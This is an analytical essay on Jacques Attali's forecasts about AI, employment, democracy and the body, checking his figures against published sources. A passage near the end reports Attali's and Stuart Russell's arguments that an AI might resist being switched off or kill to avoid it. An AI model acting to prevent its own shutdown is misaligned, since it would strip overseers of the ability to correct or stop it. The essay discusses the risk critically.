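# Jacques Attali's warnings about AI, work, democracy and the future of humanity

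## Who is Jacques Attali, and how does he forecast the future?

Jacques Attali (born 1943) is a French economist, essayist and former presidential adviser who has written about the future of technology since the 1970s. In columns, books and talks, he warns that artificial intelligence (AI) will remove skilled jobs and weaken democracy, and that it could turn against humanity. He wants binding worldwide law to govern it. He was less alarmed in 2017, when he told the University of Geneva's magazine, Campus, in *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain*, that the machine remained light years from the human brain in tasks that call for constant anticipation. In 2026, he wrote on his website that AI "seems out of control".

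Attali bases his warnings on a theory of history much older than the current generation of AI. He set it out in its best-known form in *A Brief History of the Future* (2006), which already contains several of the ideas he now applies to AI.

### Career

Born in Algiers, Attali moved to Paris with his family in 1956. He came first in his class at the École Polytechnique, France's leading engineering school, and went on to the École des Mines, Sciences Po and the École Nationale d'Administration (ENA), which for decades trained the country's senior civil servants. He earned a doctorate in economics in 1972 and taught the subject at Paris-Dauphine and at Polytechnique.

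Attali ran François Mitterrand's presidential campaign in 1974. When Mitterrand won in 1981, Attali became his special adviser and stayed until 1991. He sent Mitterrand notes every evening, attended cabinet meetings and prepared the president's summits with other heads of government. The Berggruen Institute's biography, *Jacques Attali*, also credits him with founding the charity Action contre la Faim and Eureka, a European research programme for new technologies.

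In 1991 Attali became the first president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which governments had set up in London to help formerly communist countries build market economies. He left in 1993, after the British press attacked the bank's spending on itself, including the work on its headquarters. Attali replied that an international working group he did not belong to had supervised that work, and the bank's governors formally approved his management when he left. But the details of inefficiency and extravagance went largely uncontested, and his reputation suffered.

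Attali founded a consultancy, Attali & Associés, in 1994. In 1998 he founded a non-profit, PlaNet Finance, to support microfinance (small loans to people whom banks do not serve). It is now called Positive Planet, and he still heads it. Presidents of the right and the left continued to ask him for reports. For Nicolas Sarkozy he chaired a 42-member commission on French growth, and he made Emmanuel Macron, then a young civil servant, its deputy rapporteur. For François Hollande he wrote about the "positive economy", an economy run for the interests of future generations.

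Attali has also been a columnist for the weekly *L'Express* and the business daily *Les Echos*. By 2016 his publisher counted more than a thousand editorials in *L'Express* alone, and between 1969 and 2023 he published 86 books. This quantity matters when judging his record, because an author who makes so many forecasts will get some right whatever his method.

### The method of "A Brief History of the Future"

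In *Une brève histoire de l'avenir* (*A Brief History of the Future*), Attali looks for regularities in past centuries, extends them a few decades, and then describes the point at which they break. He concedes in the foreword that most writing about the future merely prolongs the present, and that accidents matter: if the assassin at Sarajevo had missed in 1914, the First World War might not have begun, or not in the same way. He still holds that history obeys laws, and that people who know them can foresee its course and steer it.

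The most general of these laws is that history "flows in a single, stubborn, and very particular direction" (quoted in Elhefnawy's 2010 review, *A Brief History of the Future*), towards individual freedom. Religious, military and economic powers coexist in every society, and one of them controls the surplus. Under the ritual order, priests decide how much of it goes to sacrifices; under the imperial order, soldiers spend it on monuments; and under the market order, merchants invest it productively. When a ruling group can no longer defend its hold on wealth, another replaces it.

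Attali dates the present market order from the twelfth century and gives it nine successive centres: Bruges, Venice, Antwerp, Genoa, Amsterdam, London, Boston, New York and, since 1980, Los Angeles, by which he means California as far north as Silicon Valley. To become the centre, a city must be the main communications hub of its time, with rich farmland and industry behind it. It also needs bankers bold enough to finance inventive people, and the force to control trade routes and raw materials. Above all, it must turn a service that people perform for one another into a mass-produced object. Kirkus Reviews lists a technology for each city, from the stern rudder in Bruges to the microprocessor in Los Angeles. A centre declines when its defence costs too much, its debts pile up and finance pays better than industry, all of which Attali saw in the United States in 2006.

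Attali calls the characteristic product of the Californian period the "nomadic object", a term he says he introduced in 1985 for a portable device that stores, processes and transmits information. Banks and large firms were overloaded with office work. The microprocessor made that work cheap to automate, and companies then sold the same capacity to the public in personal computers and mobile phones. In Attali's scheme, these goods play the part that cars and household appliances played in the Boston and New York periods. He expected their successors to allow self-surveillance, in which people measure their own health and conduct against norms set by insurers. He also expected human beings eventually to become manufactured objects, or artefacts, themselves.

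Extending trends is the simplest part of Attali's method and sometimes the sloppiest. He assumes that the world economy will keep growing at 4 per cent a year and concludes that it will be 80 per cent larger by 2025, but compounding that rate over the nineteen years from 2006 gives about 110 per cent. He also says that growth had never before reached 4 per cent. Elhefnawy disputes this because the world economy did grow at that rate between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, before growing at about 3 per cent a year after 1980 on the more generous measures. Richardson (2007), in a review for the journal *Foresight* titled *Une brève histoire de l'avenir (A Brief History of the Future)*, admired Attali's command of statistics but noted that he documents none of them.

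In Attali's account, the break comes from a mismatch between markets, which cross national borders, and democracy, which works only within them. By about 2035, global markets and large companies exhaust the United States financially and politically, and it stops running the world. About ten regional powers manage world affairs for a while, followed by three "waves".

The first is the hyperempire, a world market without a world state, which he places around 2050. Private firms take over health care and schooling, then the police, the courts and the army. Contracts replace laws. A mobile elite of "hypernomads" governs without a fixed territory, while masses of destitute migrants crowd the borders. This order makes everyone rivals and so provokes the hyperconflict, in which states, mercenaries, pirates and religious movements fight over oil, water, land and belief with weapons that could end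 the human race. If humanity survives, hyperdemocracy arrives around 2060 at the earliest. World and continental institutions then limit the market, and a "relational" economy, which provides services without seeking profit, gradually displaces it.

The dates are less precise than they look. Iketani (池谷) (2017), a Japanese admirer of the book, writes in *21 世紀の歴史* that the hyperempire begins around 2040. In his own foreword, Attali writes that it takes hold around 2050, but Publishers Weekly's review, *A Brief History of the Future*, says it collapses by then.

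In Attali's forecast, "transhumans" bring about hyperdemocracy. He uses the word for altruists who act for others and for future generations, and who run charities, microfinance lenders and other bodies that put the common good before profit. The word usually refers to people enhanced by technology, but Elhefnawy reports that Attali finds the technological remaking of human beings revolting. Elhefnawy describes Attali's transhumans as a fourth power after the priest, the soldier and the merchant, but notes that Attali, as the founder of PlaNet Finance, has reason to overrate the organisations they run. Elhefnawy also finds little in the book to explain how these organisations would prevail against private empires and world war. In *Time*'s review, *A Brief History of the Future* (2009), Alyssa Fetini found the transhuman utopia "a bit hard to swallow".

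Attali's argument also has an earlier gap, between his history of capitalism and his forecast. Nine successive centres would suggest a tenth, as Attali says at the end of that history. But as a reviewer in the NZ Herald noticed, he then predicts a world with no single centre. He may be right, but the pattern he spent a third of the book establishing does not support this prediction. The economist Bates (2010) doubted even the ninth case, finding it hard to see Los Angeles as the one core city of the present world economy. Bates also found no reason why globalisation should leave the West resembling today's Africa, as Attali says it will.

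### How the dated forecasts turned out

China makes a good test, because Attali forecast its economy by extending trends and its politics by applying a law.

Attali correctly forecast that China's economic output would pass Japan's, though it did so in 2010 rather than 2015. If anything, he was too cautious about China's growth. He expected China to produce 7 per cent of world output in 2015, but the actual share was about 15 per cent. He also forecast an income of $6,000 a head in 2025, when it was roughly $13,000.

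Attali wrote that the Chinese Communist Party would disappear "one way or another" around 2025, after 76 years in power, because no party anywhere had lasted more than 70. As of December 2026, the party still governs. His rule was already false when he wrote it, since the Soviet Communists had ruled from 1917 to 1991. He also argued that no authoritarian regime survives prosperity for long, citing Franco, Pinochet, Suharto and Marcos, but examples of regimes that fell don't show that all such regimes do. Mitter (2025) observes in *The Once and Future China* that at any point in China's modern history, a forecast of the country twenty years ahead would almost certainly have been wrong. This makes Attali's mistake easier to excuse, but not his confidence.

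Attali's most famous success is harder to score, because he got the mechanism right but the date wrong by about two decades. *Time* credited him with predicting the American financial collapse as early as 2006. In the passage that Iketani quotes, American households have to sell the homes they have pledged as collateral, house prices collapse, and the credit built on them collapses too. Attali had also singled out how fast the debts held or guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were growing, and the US government had to rescue both mortgage companies in 2008. But he dated the great crisis to between 2025 and 2030, as both Elhefnawy and Bates report, and only a footnote in the English edition suggests that 2008 might have been it. Elsewhere in the book, he lists the bursting of the American housing bubble among the questions that seem impossible to answer.

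Attali correctly forecast that India would be the most populous country by 2025, with 1.4 billion people. It passed China in 2023. This was easy to predict, since most of the people concerned were already alive. According to Richardson's summary, he also forecast that life expectancy in the developed countries would exceed 90 by 2025, but no country has come near that. Japan has one of the highest life expectancies, at about 84.

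His earlier books also contained wrong forecasts. In *Millennium* (1991), he predicted growing wealth for the West and Japan and a marginal place for India and China, according to reading notes hosted by IIT Kanpur. In *A Brief History of the Future*, he admits that he once thought Tokyo might become the next centre, and says Japan failed to attract the world's elites or to promote individualism. Those reasons may be right, but he found them after Tokyo had failed to become the centre. If Tokyo had succeeded, he could have cited the financial power and technology that he also credits it with.

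### Can such a forecast fail?

Attali's three waves, hyperempire, hyperconflict and hyperdemocracy, are much harder to disprove than his forecasts that give a number and a year. Elhefnawy remarks that "just about every kind of conflict" that defence intellectuals have predicted turns up in the account of hyperconflict. Any war will seem to confirm a forecast that broad. Attali also writes that the waves will overlap and already do, which makes them even harder to test, because a reader can find signs of all three in the same week's news. Publishers Weekly was blunter and called his historical laws "illusory".

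Despite this objection, later readers will be able to check Attali's claims that America will no longer run the world by 2035 and that private firms will be in charge of armies and courts by 2050. Elhefnawy already doubts the second claim, arguing that business interests have in practice captured states and turned them to their own purposes, and so have little reason to abolish states.

In his defence, Attali says in the foreword that he wrote the book so that the future would not resemble what he fears. By that standard, a warning succeeds if it prevents what it describes. In a later column, *Sound the alarm*, he complains that he is called the "bearer of bad news" far too often, and argues that those who confront risks in time best survive them.

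This argument is a sound case for issuing warnings, since a flood warning hasn't failed if people leave the valley and no one drowns. To defend a forecaster's record, it also needs evidence that somebody heeded the warning and that the outcome changed as a result. Without that evidence, we can't distinguish a disaster that was averted from one that was never coming. The argument also doesn't defend forecasts that were not warnings, such as the lifespan of 90.

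It is also hard to reconcile with another of his complaints. Attali writes on his website that the broad outlines of the world of 2026 were visible in 2002, "yet we failed to take them into account at all". If nobody heeded those forecasts, they can't have prevented anything, and they have to be judged as ordinary predictions.

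## What does Attali say AI will do to jobs, and do his figures hold?

Attali expects AI to do to lawyers, translators, accountants, financial analysts and journalists what machines did to craftsmen such as weavers, who went from owning a loom and knowing a trade to tending someone else's machine for a wage. In a March 2023 column, written just after he tried GPT-4, he wrote, "Once again, technical progress will proletarianise activities requiring very high qualifications." He expected consultants, engineers, architects, video game designers and programmers to follow. In an August 2026 column, he added that this upheaval is much faster than earlier industrial revolutions, "which gave societies time to adapt", and that no training programme is ready for it.

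The argument follows from his theory of history, in which mass-produced objects keep replacing services. The washing machine replaced the laundress, and software now replaces some of the advice people used to buy from an accountant. In a December 2026 column, *Avec un milliard de robots humanoïdes en service en 2030*, Attali adds that each new object makes room for new services, which later objects replace in turn. So he doesn't expect work to end. He thinks engineers and technicians will have to design, build, train and maintain the machines. He also expects a new kind of expert, who will notice weak signals, choose strategies and give people attention and care.

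The same column has a much longer list of people at risk, from farmers, shopkeepers and factory workers to bankers, lawyers and interpreters. Attali says software and robots could replace all of them "partially or totally". That wording covers both a lawyer who uses a program to search case law and a lawyer with no clients left, so almost any outcome would fit it, which makes the claim harder to check than his numbers.

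### What is new since ChatGPT

In 2017 Attali told Campus that the disappearance of repetitive tasks through automation was "rather an opportunity", because it would move people into more interesting work. He said that education, training and the management of working time would take care of the change, and that humanity had three thousand years' experience with them. He thought the real risk was managing the transition badly.

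Attali had also begun to worry about the professions, probably before ChatGPT was released. In an undated column, he writes that secretaries, factory workers, postmen and bank clerks will lose their tasks to machines. He thinks these people need help to retrain but doesn't see the loss itself as a threat to society. He is more concerned about lawyers, magistrates, journalists and teachers of the humanities, because they defend freedom. Software would automate the study of case law and write newspaper articles. He already calls this "proletarianization", by which he means a loss of pay and standing as much as a loss of jobs.

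So the list of threatened professions is older than his recent columns. Since 2023 he has added the statistics and the claim about speed. In 2017 three thousand years of experience seemed to him enough to manage the transition, and by 2026 he thought the past was a poor guide. Changing his mind was reasonable, since no program in 2017 could draft a passable contract on request. But the case for alarm now depends heavily on his figures, which he usually gives without a reference.

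### A quarter of jobs, or a quarter of tasks?

In March 2023 Attali wrote that, "according to recent studies", generative AI could very soon replace a quarter of all jobs in the United States and Europe. He named none of the studies. The figure matches a Goldman Sachs report of the same month, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by the economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani. They estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of work *tasks*, but they expected it to replace only about 7 per cent of US employment and to assist the people in another 63 per cent. In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter in the yearly employment report of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), Green (2023) treats the Goldman Sachs numbers as estimates of exposure, meaning that AI could do some of the tasks in a job, and warns that exposure doesn't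 necessarily lead to automation.

Suppose AI takes over a quarter of the work in an accounting firm with four employees. If clients want the same accounts as before, three people can produce them, and a quarter of the jobs disappear. If the firm cuts its prices and clients order a third more work, it still needs all four employees. Economists call the first outcome the displacement effect and the second the productivity effect. New tasks that need people can also appear, which is called the reinstatement effect. We can't tell from a count of automatable tasks which of these effects will dominate.

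How many jobs AI eliminates depends heavily on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury paper by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), reproduces OpenAI's estimates of this response for several occupations. In these estimates, demand for the work of graphic designers and software developers rises by a larger percentage than its price falls, while demand for firefighters and chief executives hardly changes. Attali lists both designers and developers among the threatened. OpenAI has an obvious interest in reassuring estimates, but the mechanism has precedents, and the paper gives the examples of bank clerks after cash machines arrived and accountants after office software did.

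### Four million French jobs

In August 2026 Attali wrote that, according to the OECD, four million jobs in France, "a quarter of the workforce", are at high risk of disappearing. These two figures are inconsistent, because about 30 million people work in France. Four million is about 13 per cent of them, and a quarter would be 7.5 million.

The closest OECD figure to the four million comes from *The Future of Work* (2019), which estimates that 16.4 per cent of French jobs are at high risk of automation. That is between 4.4 and 4.9 million jobs, depending on the year of the employment data. The estimate predates generative AI. In the same note, the OECD wrote that a sharp fall in overall employment was unlikely.

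The "quarter" may come from Green's chapter, where the occupations at highest risk account for 27 per cent of employment. This is an average across OECD countries, although a 2026 document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, gives it as the figure for France. The OECD's researchers asked experts how easily machines could replace about a hundred skills and abilities, ranked occupations by the result, and classed the top quarter of occupations as highest-risk. This method would have put roughly a quarter of jobs in that group even if machines could do very little.

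The ranking doesn't support Attali's argument either. It covers robots and other machines as well as AI, and it places high-skill occupations at the least risk and construction and farming near the highest.

The OECD has since published both a lower and a higher figure for France. Its *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024* (2024) reports that only 5.1 per cent of French workers are at high risk from the automation technologies available at the end of 2021, but that generative AI could speed up a good part of the work of 30.9 per cent. French regions rank in nearly the opposite order on the two measures. The Paris region has the lowest risk of automation in France, at 1.7 per cent, and the highest exposure to generative AI, at 41.5 per cent.

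| Source | What it counts | Share of jobs | Number, if 30 million people work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Jobs with at least a 70% likelihood of automation | 16.4% | 4.9 million |
| Green, 2023 | Jobs in the riskiest quarter of occupations | 27% (OECD average) | 8.1 million |
| OECD, 2024 | Jobs in which more than 25% of skills and abilities are highly automatable | 5.1% | 1.5 million |
| OECD, 2024 | Jobs in which generative AI could halve the time needed for at least 20% of tasks | 30.9% | 9.3 million |

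None of these is a forecast of jobs that will disappear, so Attali's phrase "at high risk of disappearing" is too strong whichever one he used.

Attali isn't alone in this. SKEMA Publika's *Artificial intelligence and employment* reports that a study by the credit insurer Coface and a French observatory of threatened jobs puts nearly 5 million jobs in France at risk by the end of the decade. According to Chopard and colleagues, Coface's economists estimated that AI could automate 16.3 per cent of the *tasks* in French jobs within two to five years. Since 16.3 per cent of 30 million is 4.9 million, the jobs figure seems to come from treating a share of tasks as a share of jobs. The Assemblée nationale document corrects the press on this point and adds that the study leaves out AI's effect on demand.

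Attali's other August figure comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He writes that 40 per cent of jobs worldwide "will be affected or even eliminated". In 2024 the IMF estimated that AI would affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in rich countries. That 60 per cent was made up of 27 per cent where AI would mostly help the worker and 33 per cent where it might take over important tasks. "Affected" is therefore fair, but "or even eliminated" is Attali's own addition. The International Labour Organization distinguishes more clearly between replacing jobs and changing them. According to its 2025 figures, as reported by the business school ESCP, AI could replace about 5 per cent of jobs in developed countries and transform nearly one in four worldwide.

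### A billion humanoid robots

In December 2026 Attali wrote that a billion humanoid robots will be in service by 2030, with 300 million in China and 80 million in the United States, and that 90 per cent will have industrial and commercial uses. He gives no source. All four numbers match a forecast that the bank Morgan Stanley published in 2025, but that forecast is for 2050. The bank predicted just over a billion humanoids, with 302 million in China, 78 million in the United States, and about 90 per cent in industrial and commercial work. It expected adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s.

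The 2030 date is unrealistic, because reaching a billion in four years would require factories to build about 250 million humanoids a year, nearly three times the number of motor vehicles the world produces. The market research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoids were shipped in 2025. Even if manufacturers shipped ten times as many in 2026, fewer than 200,000 would now be in use. For comparison, the world's factories installed roughly 540,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2024.

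This looks like a slip, because the rest of the column is about the world up to 2050. Attali's predictions for 2050 do not depend on the 2030 figure. He expects that robots with AI will by then be able to do at least two-thirds of what people can do today. He expects them to fight fires, clear mines, sort and handle goods, and drive lorries, trains and planes. At home, they will empty the dishwasher, order groceries and help to look after people with disabilities.

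But the slip matters because his main argument is about speed, and he put the date in the column's title. If a billion humanoids arrived within four years, no school or training centre could keep up. Over twenty-four years, many of today's workers will retire, and young people can choose their trades knowing that the robots are coming. By his own account, people had that kind of time to adapt in earlier industrial revolutions.

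### What has happened to employment so far

The clearest sign of damage is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). According to Chopard and colleagues' summary, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025. The fall appeared in occupations where AI automates the work, but not in those where it mainly assists people. Two other US studies, one of them by Anthropic, suggest a similar pattern. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on workers of any age in 2023 and 2024.

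France shows a similar pattern, though the cause is less certain. Employment in IT and information services fell by 3 per cent between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. It fell only among workers under 30 and rose slightly among older workers. INSEE, the national statistics office, did not establish that AI was responsible, and the French economy was also weakening. By the autumn of 2026 the figures were worse. Actu Alt Plus' *L’IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) reports no mass layoffs, but 28 per cent fewer permanent contracts for young people in the most exposed occupations. Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. That is a serious problem for people leaving university, but even if every missing contract were a lost job, it would take 53 years at this rate to reach four million.

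Total employment has held up better. Most of the recent studies listed by Chopard and colleagues find no clear effect of AI on total employment, though one finds a fall in the United Kingdom. US employers blamed AI for only 4.5 to 6.2 per cent of the redundancies they announced in the United States in 2025, and some of those employers were probably using it as an excuse. In a survey of 1,000 US business leaders, 59 per cent admitted to citing AI to explain hiring freezes. The OECD, which Attali cites as an authority, published its 2026 employment report a month before his August column, and Bada (2026), in *L'IA, tueuse d'emplois ?*, summarised it by saying that labour markets were holding.

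There is little sign so far that AI hits the most qualified people hardest. Chopard and colleagues find no consistent pattern by skill level. They also cite a French ranking in which telemarketers are the easiest to replace, while legal experts, architects and doctors are exposed to AI but tend to work well alongside it. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports on a study in which economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France count about 4.5 million French employees in the most exposed jobs, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top of the list. Attali once thought the loss of similar office jobs was no threat to society.

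Employment figures can't fully test Attali's prediction that AI will "proletarianise" the professions, though. If translators or junior lawyers keep their jobs but earn less, he will have been right.

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, expects smaller losses than Attali does. His 2024 estimate for the United States was about 5 per cent of jobs, the bottom of the range that Chopard and colleagues collected, which runs up to 60 per cent. But he has become more worried, and by September 2026 he put the share of jobs under threat at 8 to 9 per cent, according to Atlantico's *Le prix Nobel d'économie Daron Acemoglu sonne l'alerte sur l'IA* (2026). In October he described a worst case in which US unemployment triples within ten years, as Developpez.com reported in *Un éminent économiste met en garde que l'IA pourrait tripler le chômage*.

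Other economists now share Attali's concern about speed. In 2026, more than 200 economists and researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy faster and on a larger scale than the Industrial Revolution did. Developpez.com covered it in *Les économistes commencent à se rallier à l'idée que l'IA détruit*.

Past data can't settle the question, because most of these studies describe older models and only about a fifth of firms in the European Union used AI in 2025. Chopard and colleagues consider gradual change more likely than mass replacement. They recall a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47 per cent of US jobs at risk from computers, but mass losses did not follow. Chopard and colleagues also accept that AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own, could replace skilled labour on a massive scale.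 In March 2023, Attali claimed that AI could replace a quarter of jobs "very soon". Nothing close to that has happened more than three and a half years later, though it is too early to judge his longer-term forecast.

### Training for which jobs?

Attali proposes "massive training" for the occupations that AI will not eliminate. In a talk at HEC Paris, *Jacques Attali : The 3 Major Threats of The Next 50 Years*, he said that education must become continuous and personalised. He is right that France starts from a weak position. According to the 2019 OECD note, only 31.6 per cent of French adults had taken vocational training in the previous year, and low-skilled workers trained far less than high-skilled ones. Slow retraining also reduces the economic benefit of automation. Chopard and colleagues cite a simulation for France in which the slow movement of workers between jobs cancels 40 per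 cent of the economic benefit of robots.

In the August column, Attali gives training a single line, with no budget, number of places or list of occupations. Some of the jobs he expects to last are in care and teaching, and in his undated column he complains that these depend on taxes, which governments find increasingly hard to raise. Yet his first remedy in the August column is to cut the French public debt through a "structural adjustment", so France would have to pay for more nurses and teachers while reducing its debt.

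Retraining also does little for the group worst off in the payroll data. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job in software, for example, has just finished training. Junior staff learn by doing the routine work that AI now does, and Chopard and colleagues warn that firms could later run short of people able to fill senior posts. Attali expects people to keep choosing strategies and noticing weak signals, but they usually learn these skills over some years in the junior jobs that are now disappearing.

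## Why does Attali think AI threatens democracy and humanity?

Attali's fear for democracy began with the cost of health care, long before he wrote about AI. He explained it in an interview in the journalist Michel Salomon's *L'avenir de la vie* (1981). He argued that factories keep raising their output per worker, but doctors and teachers can't speed up their work in the same way, so health and education become a growing burden on the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

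### How surveillance becomes self-surveillance

Attali expected societies to respond in three stages, described in *True interview with French socialist Jacques Attali* (2021), a longer English version of the interview. First, the health system tries to control its spending, which requires monitoring how people behave and defining a way of life that keeps costs down. People then acquire devices to check their own conduct against that standard. Finally, electronic implants and medicines correct the body directly. His example was a pill linked to a microcomputer that releases a drug at regular intervals.

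The second stage is self-surveillance. Attali thought that no police would be needed to force people to be normal, because they would want to be. He expected an "invisible and decentralized" Big Brother, unlike Orwell's visible and centralized one, made up of machines that people would own for their own good. He said a country could keep all the formal rules of parliamentary democracy and still be totalitarian in everyday life. He said this about behaviour-controlling drugs, but he used much the same reasoning for devices.

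Quotations from this interview need checking, because a forged version has circulated for years. Snopes' *Did Jacques Attali Encourage Pandemic-Driven Euthanasia?* describes a text from 2017 that mixed a few of Attali's real sentences with invented passages about a pandemic. The interview itself is genuine, as BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, also reports.

In 1981 Attali didn't say which organisations would set the standards, but in *A Brief History of the Future* (2006) he gave this role to insurers. In his hyperempire, a world market without a world state, insurance companies decide how people should eat, drive and look after themselves, and they penalise customers who smoke, drink or put on weight. Employers have a similar interest, especially in the United States, where many pay for their workers' health insurance. People then police themselves to keep their cover or their job. They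 can still vote, but the rules that govern their daily lives come from contracts rather than parliaments.

In an undated column, Attali writes that AI can already predict changes in the behaviour of customers, patients and students. An insurer that could predict each customer's medical bills would have little reason to charge everyone the same price. Insurance spreads costs that nobody can foresee, so better prediction would leave the people most likely to fall ill paying for their own care.

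Insurers already price some policies this way. In September 2018 John Hancock, a large American life insurer, announced that it would stop selling traditional life insurance and include a fitness programme in every policy. Reuters reported that customers could earn lower premiums by meeting exercise targets recorded on a device such as a Fitbit or an Apple Watch, and gift cards by logging their workouts and healthy food purchases.

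This is close to what Attali described, including its being voluntary. Customers who shared no data would keep their cover and lose only the discount. But if most healthy customers accept the offer, those who refuse are increasingly people who are ill or who value their privacy, and the insurer can justify charging them more.

The case doesn't show that power has passed from governments to firms, because American states still license and regulate insurers, and a legislature could ban the discount. People also resist, as they did in early 2018 when West Virginia planned to charge public employees an extra $25 a month if they stayed out of a wellness programme that tracked their activity through an app. The state dropped the penalty after teachers and other staff protested. The employer there was a government, which also blurs Attali's contrast between states and firms.

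In 1981, Attali made a good argument against his own fear. When Salomon asked whether computers threatened freedom, Attali answered that Sweden had centralised medical files without being a dictatorship, and that some dictatorships had no such files. He concluded that democracies had to adapt their old constitutions to new technology. On this view, whether computers threaten freedom depends more on the law than on the technology, which is hard to reconcile with his later forecast that contracts will replace laws.

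### Robots for entertainment

In his December 2026 column on humanoid robots, Attali warns of distraction as well as surveillance. He expects video games to be followed by games with holograms and then with robots as playing partners. People will use brain-computer interfaces to train with a virtual coach or join a re-enactment of a historical event. The richest will still travel and enjoy the services of real people, while everyone else will have to make do with virtual versions of the same adventures.

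He attributes different motives to the two countries leading this change. The Chinese Communist Party, he writes, wants to make up for a low birth rate and keep an uncertain nation occupied so that it doesn't revolt, while large American companies want new sources of profit. In another 2026 column, Attali complains that "the most astonishing technologies are severing our connection to reality and work". He had already touched on this idea when he asked Salomon whether television was a drug.

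Attali gives no evidence for the motive he attributes to the party, and the party's conduct doesn't fit it well. In 2021 Chinese regulators limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week, which a government hoping to keep young people quiet with games would be unlikely to do. The low birth rate is enough to explain why China wants robots, because a country with fewer young workers needs machines to do their jobs. Attali's own forecast supports this explanation, since it puts most humanoid robots in industry and commerce and few in homes. Entertainment may still draw people away from politics, even if no ruler plans it.

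### The body as a product

Attali's fear for humanity also goes back to his early work on medicine. In *L'Ordre cannibale* ("The Cannibal Order", 1979), he divides the history of healing into four periods. In the first, people believe that gods cause illness by possessing them, and priests drive the gods out. In the second, from about the thirteenth century, the poor and the sick are the same people, and the police lock them up in quarantine stations and workhouses. In the third, industry needs them as workers, so doctors repair them as if they were machines. In the fourth, which Attali thought had begun, manufactured products take over the doctor's work.

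The book's title comes from the last step, because a prosthesis copies an organ or one of its functions, so in Attali's metaphor anyone who buys one consumes a piece of a body. He told Salomon that doctors would disappear as washerwomen had, and that a new class of people would make a living by designing, selling, fitting and repairing prostheses. In *La numérisation marchande généralisée ou l'urgence d'un débat*, the sociologist Roggero summarises the book's thesis that body substitutes and cloning would turn health into an immense market. Roggero thinks the big technology companies are bringing this order closer, and remarks drily that the book dates from a time when Attali still criticised capitalism.

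Once people could buy parts of a body, Attali saw no economic reason why they should stop there. He imagined couples renting wombs and buying children as they would buy peanuts or a television set. He compared genetic engineering with the internal combustion engine, which societies could have used mainly for public transport, but they chose the private car. He feared that they would make the same kind of choice with genetic engineering, and that the result would be "copies of men sold to men" and hybrids used as slaves. He told Salomon that this was a warning, and that such a world would mean "the death of man". He later called a human being made and sold this way an artefact.

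In his December 2026 column, Attali calls the artefact a "metahuman". He writes that by 2050 there will probably be metahumans sold as workers, servants and "slaves of every kind", and that people will also be able to repair themselves with their own stored stem cells. Metahumans are unrelated to his "transhumans", who are altruists. Selling metahumans would be slavery in the full sense if they can think and suffer as people do, but the moral objection is much weaker if they are sophisticated machines that can't.

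His forecasts about repairing the body have proved more accurate than his forecasts about copying it. People with diabetes can now wear a sensor and a pump that adjusts their insulin automatically, and commercial surrogacy is legal in some countries. He expected computers to conduct psychoanalytic conversations, and many people now confide in chatbots. But he also expected genetic engineering to be as familiar as the car engine within twenty years, by 2001. His theory would have the market go on to sell copies of people, but nobody does so. Governments have intervened instead. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, and France has treated it as a crime since 2004.

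In the undated column, Attali argues that the worst danger lies in combining digital technology with biology. AI would design new molecules or genetic changes, and robots would use them to create living things from animal, plant and human cells, with no person involved and no conscience to stop them. Parts of this process exist, since researchers use AI to design proteins and use robots to run experiments. But people choose the goals, and designing a protein is far easier than making a viable creature out of cells from plants and animals. The scenario improves on the usual stories of robot rebellion because machines that hate no one could still cause the harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal without supervision.

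### What he thought in 2017

Attali gave two accounts of AI, different in tone, in connection with the Latsis Prize ceremony in Geneva in October 2017. In his interview with the magazine Campus, he sounded calm. He accepted that military robots might start killing on their own initiative, or that self-driving cars might drive into crowds, but he thought people could guard against this. Engineers could build in rules like those of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots may not harm humans. They also had to keep a way of unplugging the system, because a machine might decide, for instance, that serving humanity meant destroying nature. As long as they did, he considered the risks "real but overestimated", in the magazine's summary. He worried more that talk of AI would distract people from injustice, inequality and climate change, which he considered far more urgent.

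In his lecture, according to Digital Watch's *Can we put artificial intelligence at the service of mankind?* (2017), Attali said that AI would one day become conscious because it is a machine capable of learning. He said self-aware robots might then kill people to avoid being "killed", and he wanted to make sure that AI never acquired a survival instinct. But he also hoped that people could become immortal by moving their consciousness into machines, and he thought AI could improve political institutions, since these were already rather artificial.

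The inference from learning to consciousness is weak. A spam filter learns from examples, and few people think it is becoming conscious. But the danger doesn't depend on consciousness. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. If he is right, engineers can't solve the problem just by leaving out a survival instinct, and Attali's off switch is less reliable than he assumed.

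His reasons for thinking the danger remote were no better. He told Campus that AI had the computing power of a few thousand neurons, against a billion in the brain. The brain has about 86 billion, which would have helped his case, but the number of neurons is a poor guide to what a program can do. He also thought machines would struggle to reproduce the intuitive and predictive side of human thought. But language models learn by predicting the next word, and Attali himself describes AI as a revolution in forecasting in the undated column. He sets a narrower limit there, that AI can't foresee major breaks with the past.

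### After GPT-4

Attali wrote his March 2023 column the day after asking GPT-4 to name the three biggest problems of 2050. It listed climate change, epidemics and cybercrime, but not AI. He was impressed by how quickly it wrote but still found such programs neither creative nor really useful.

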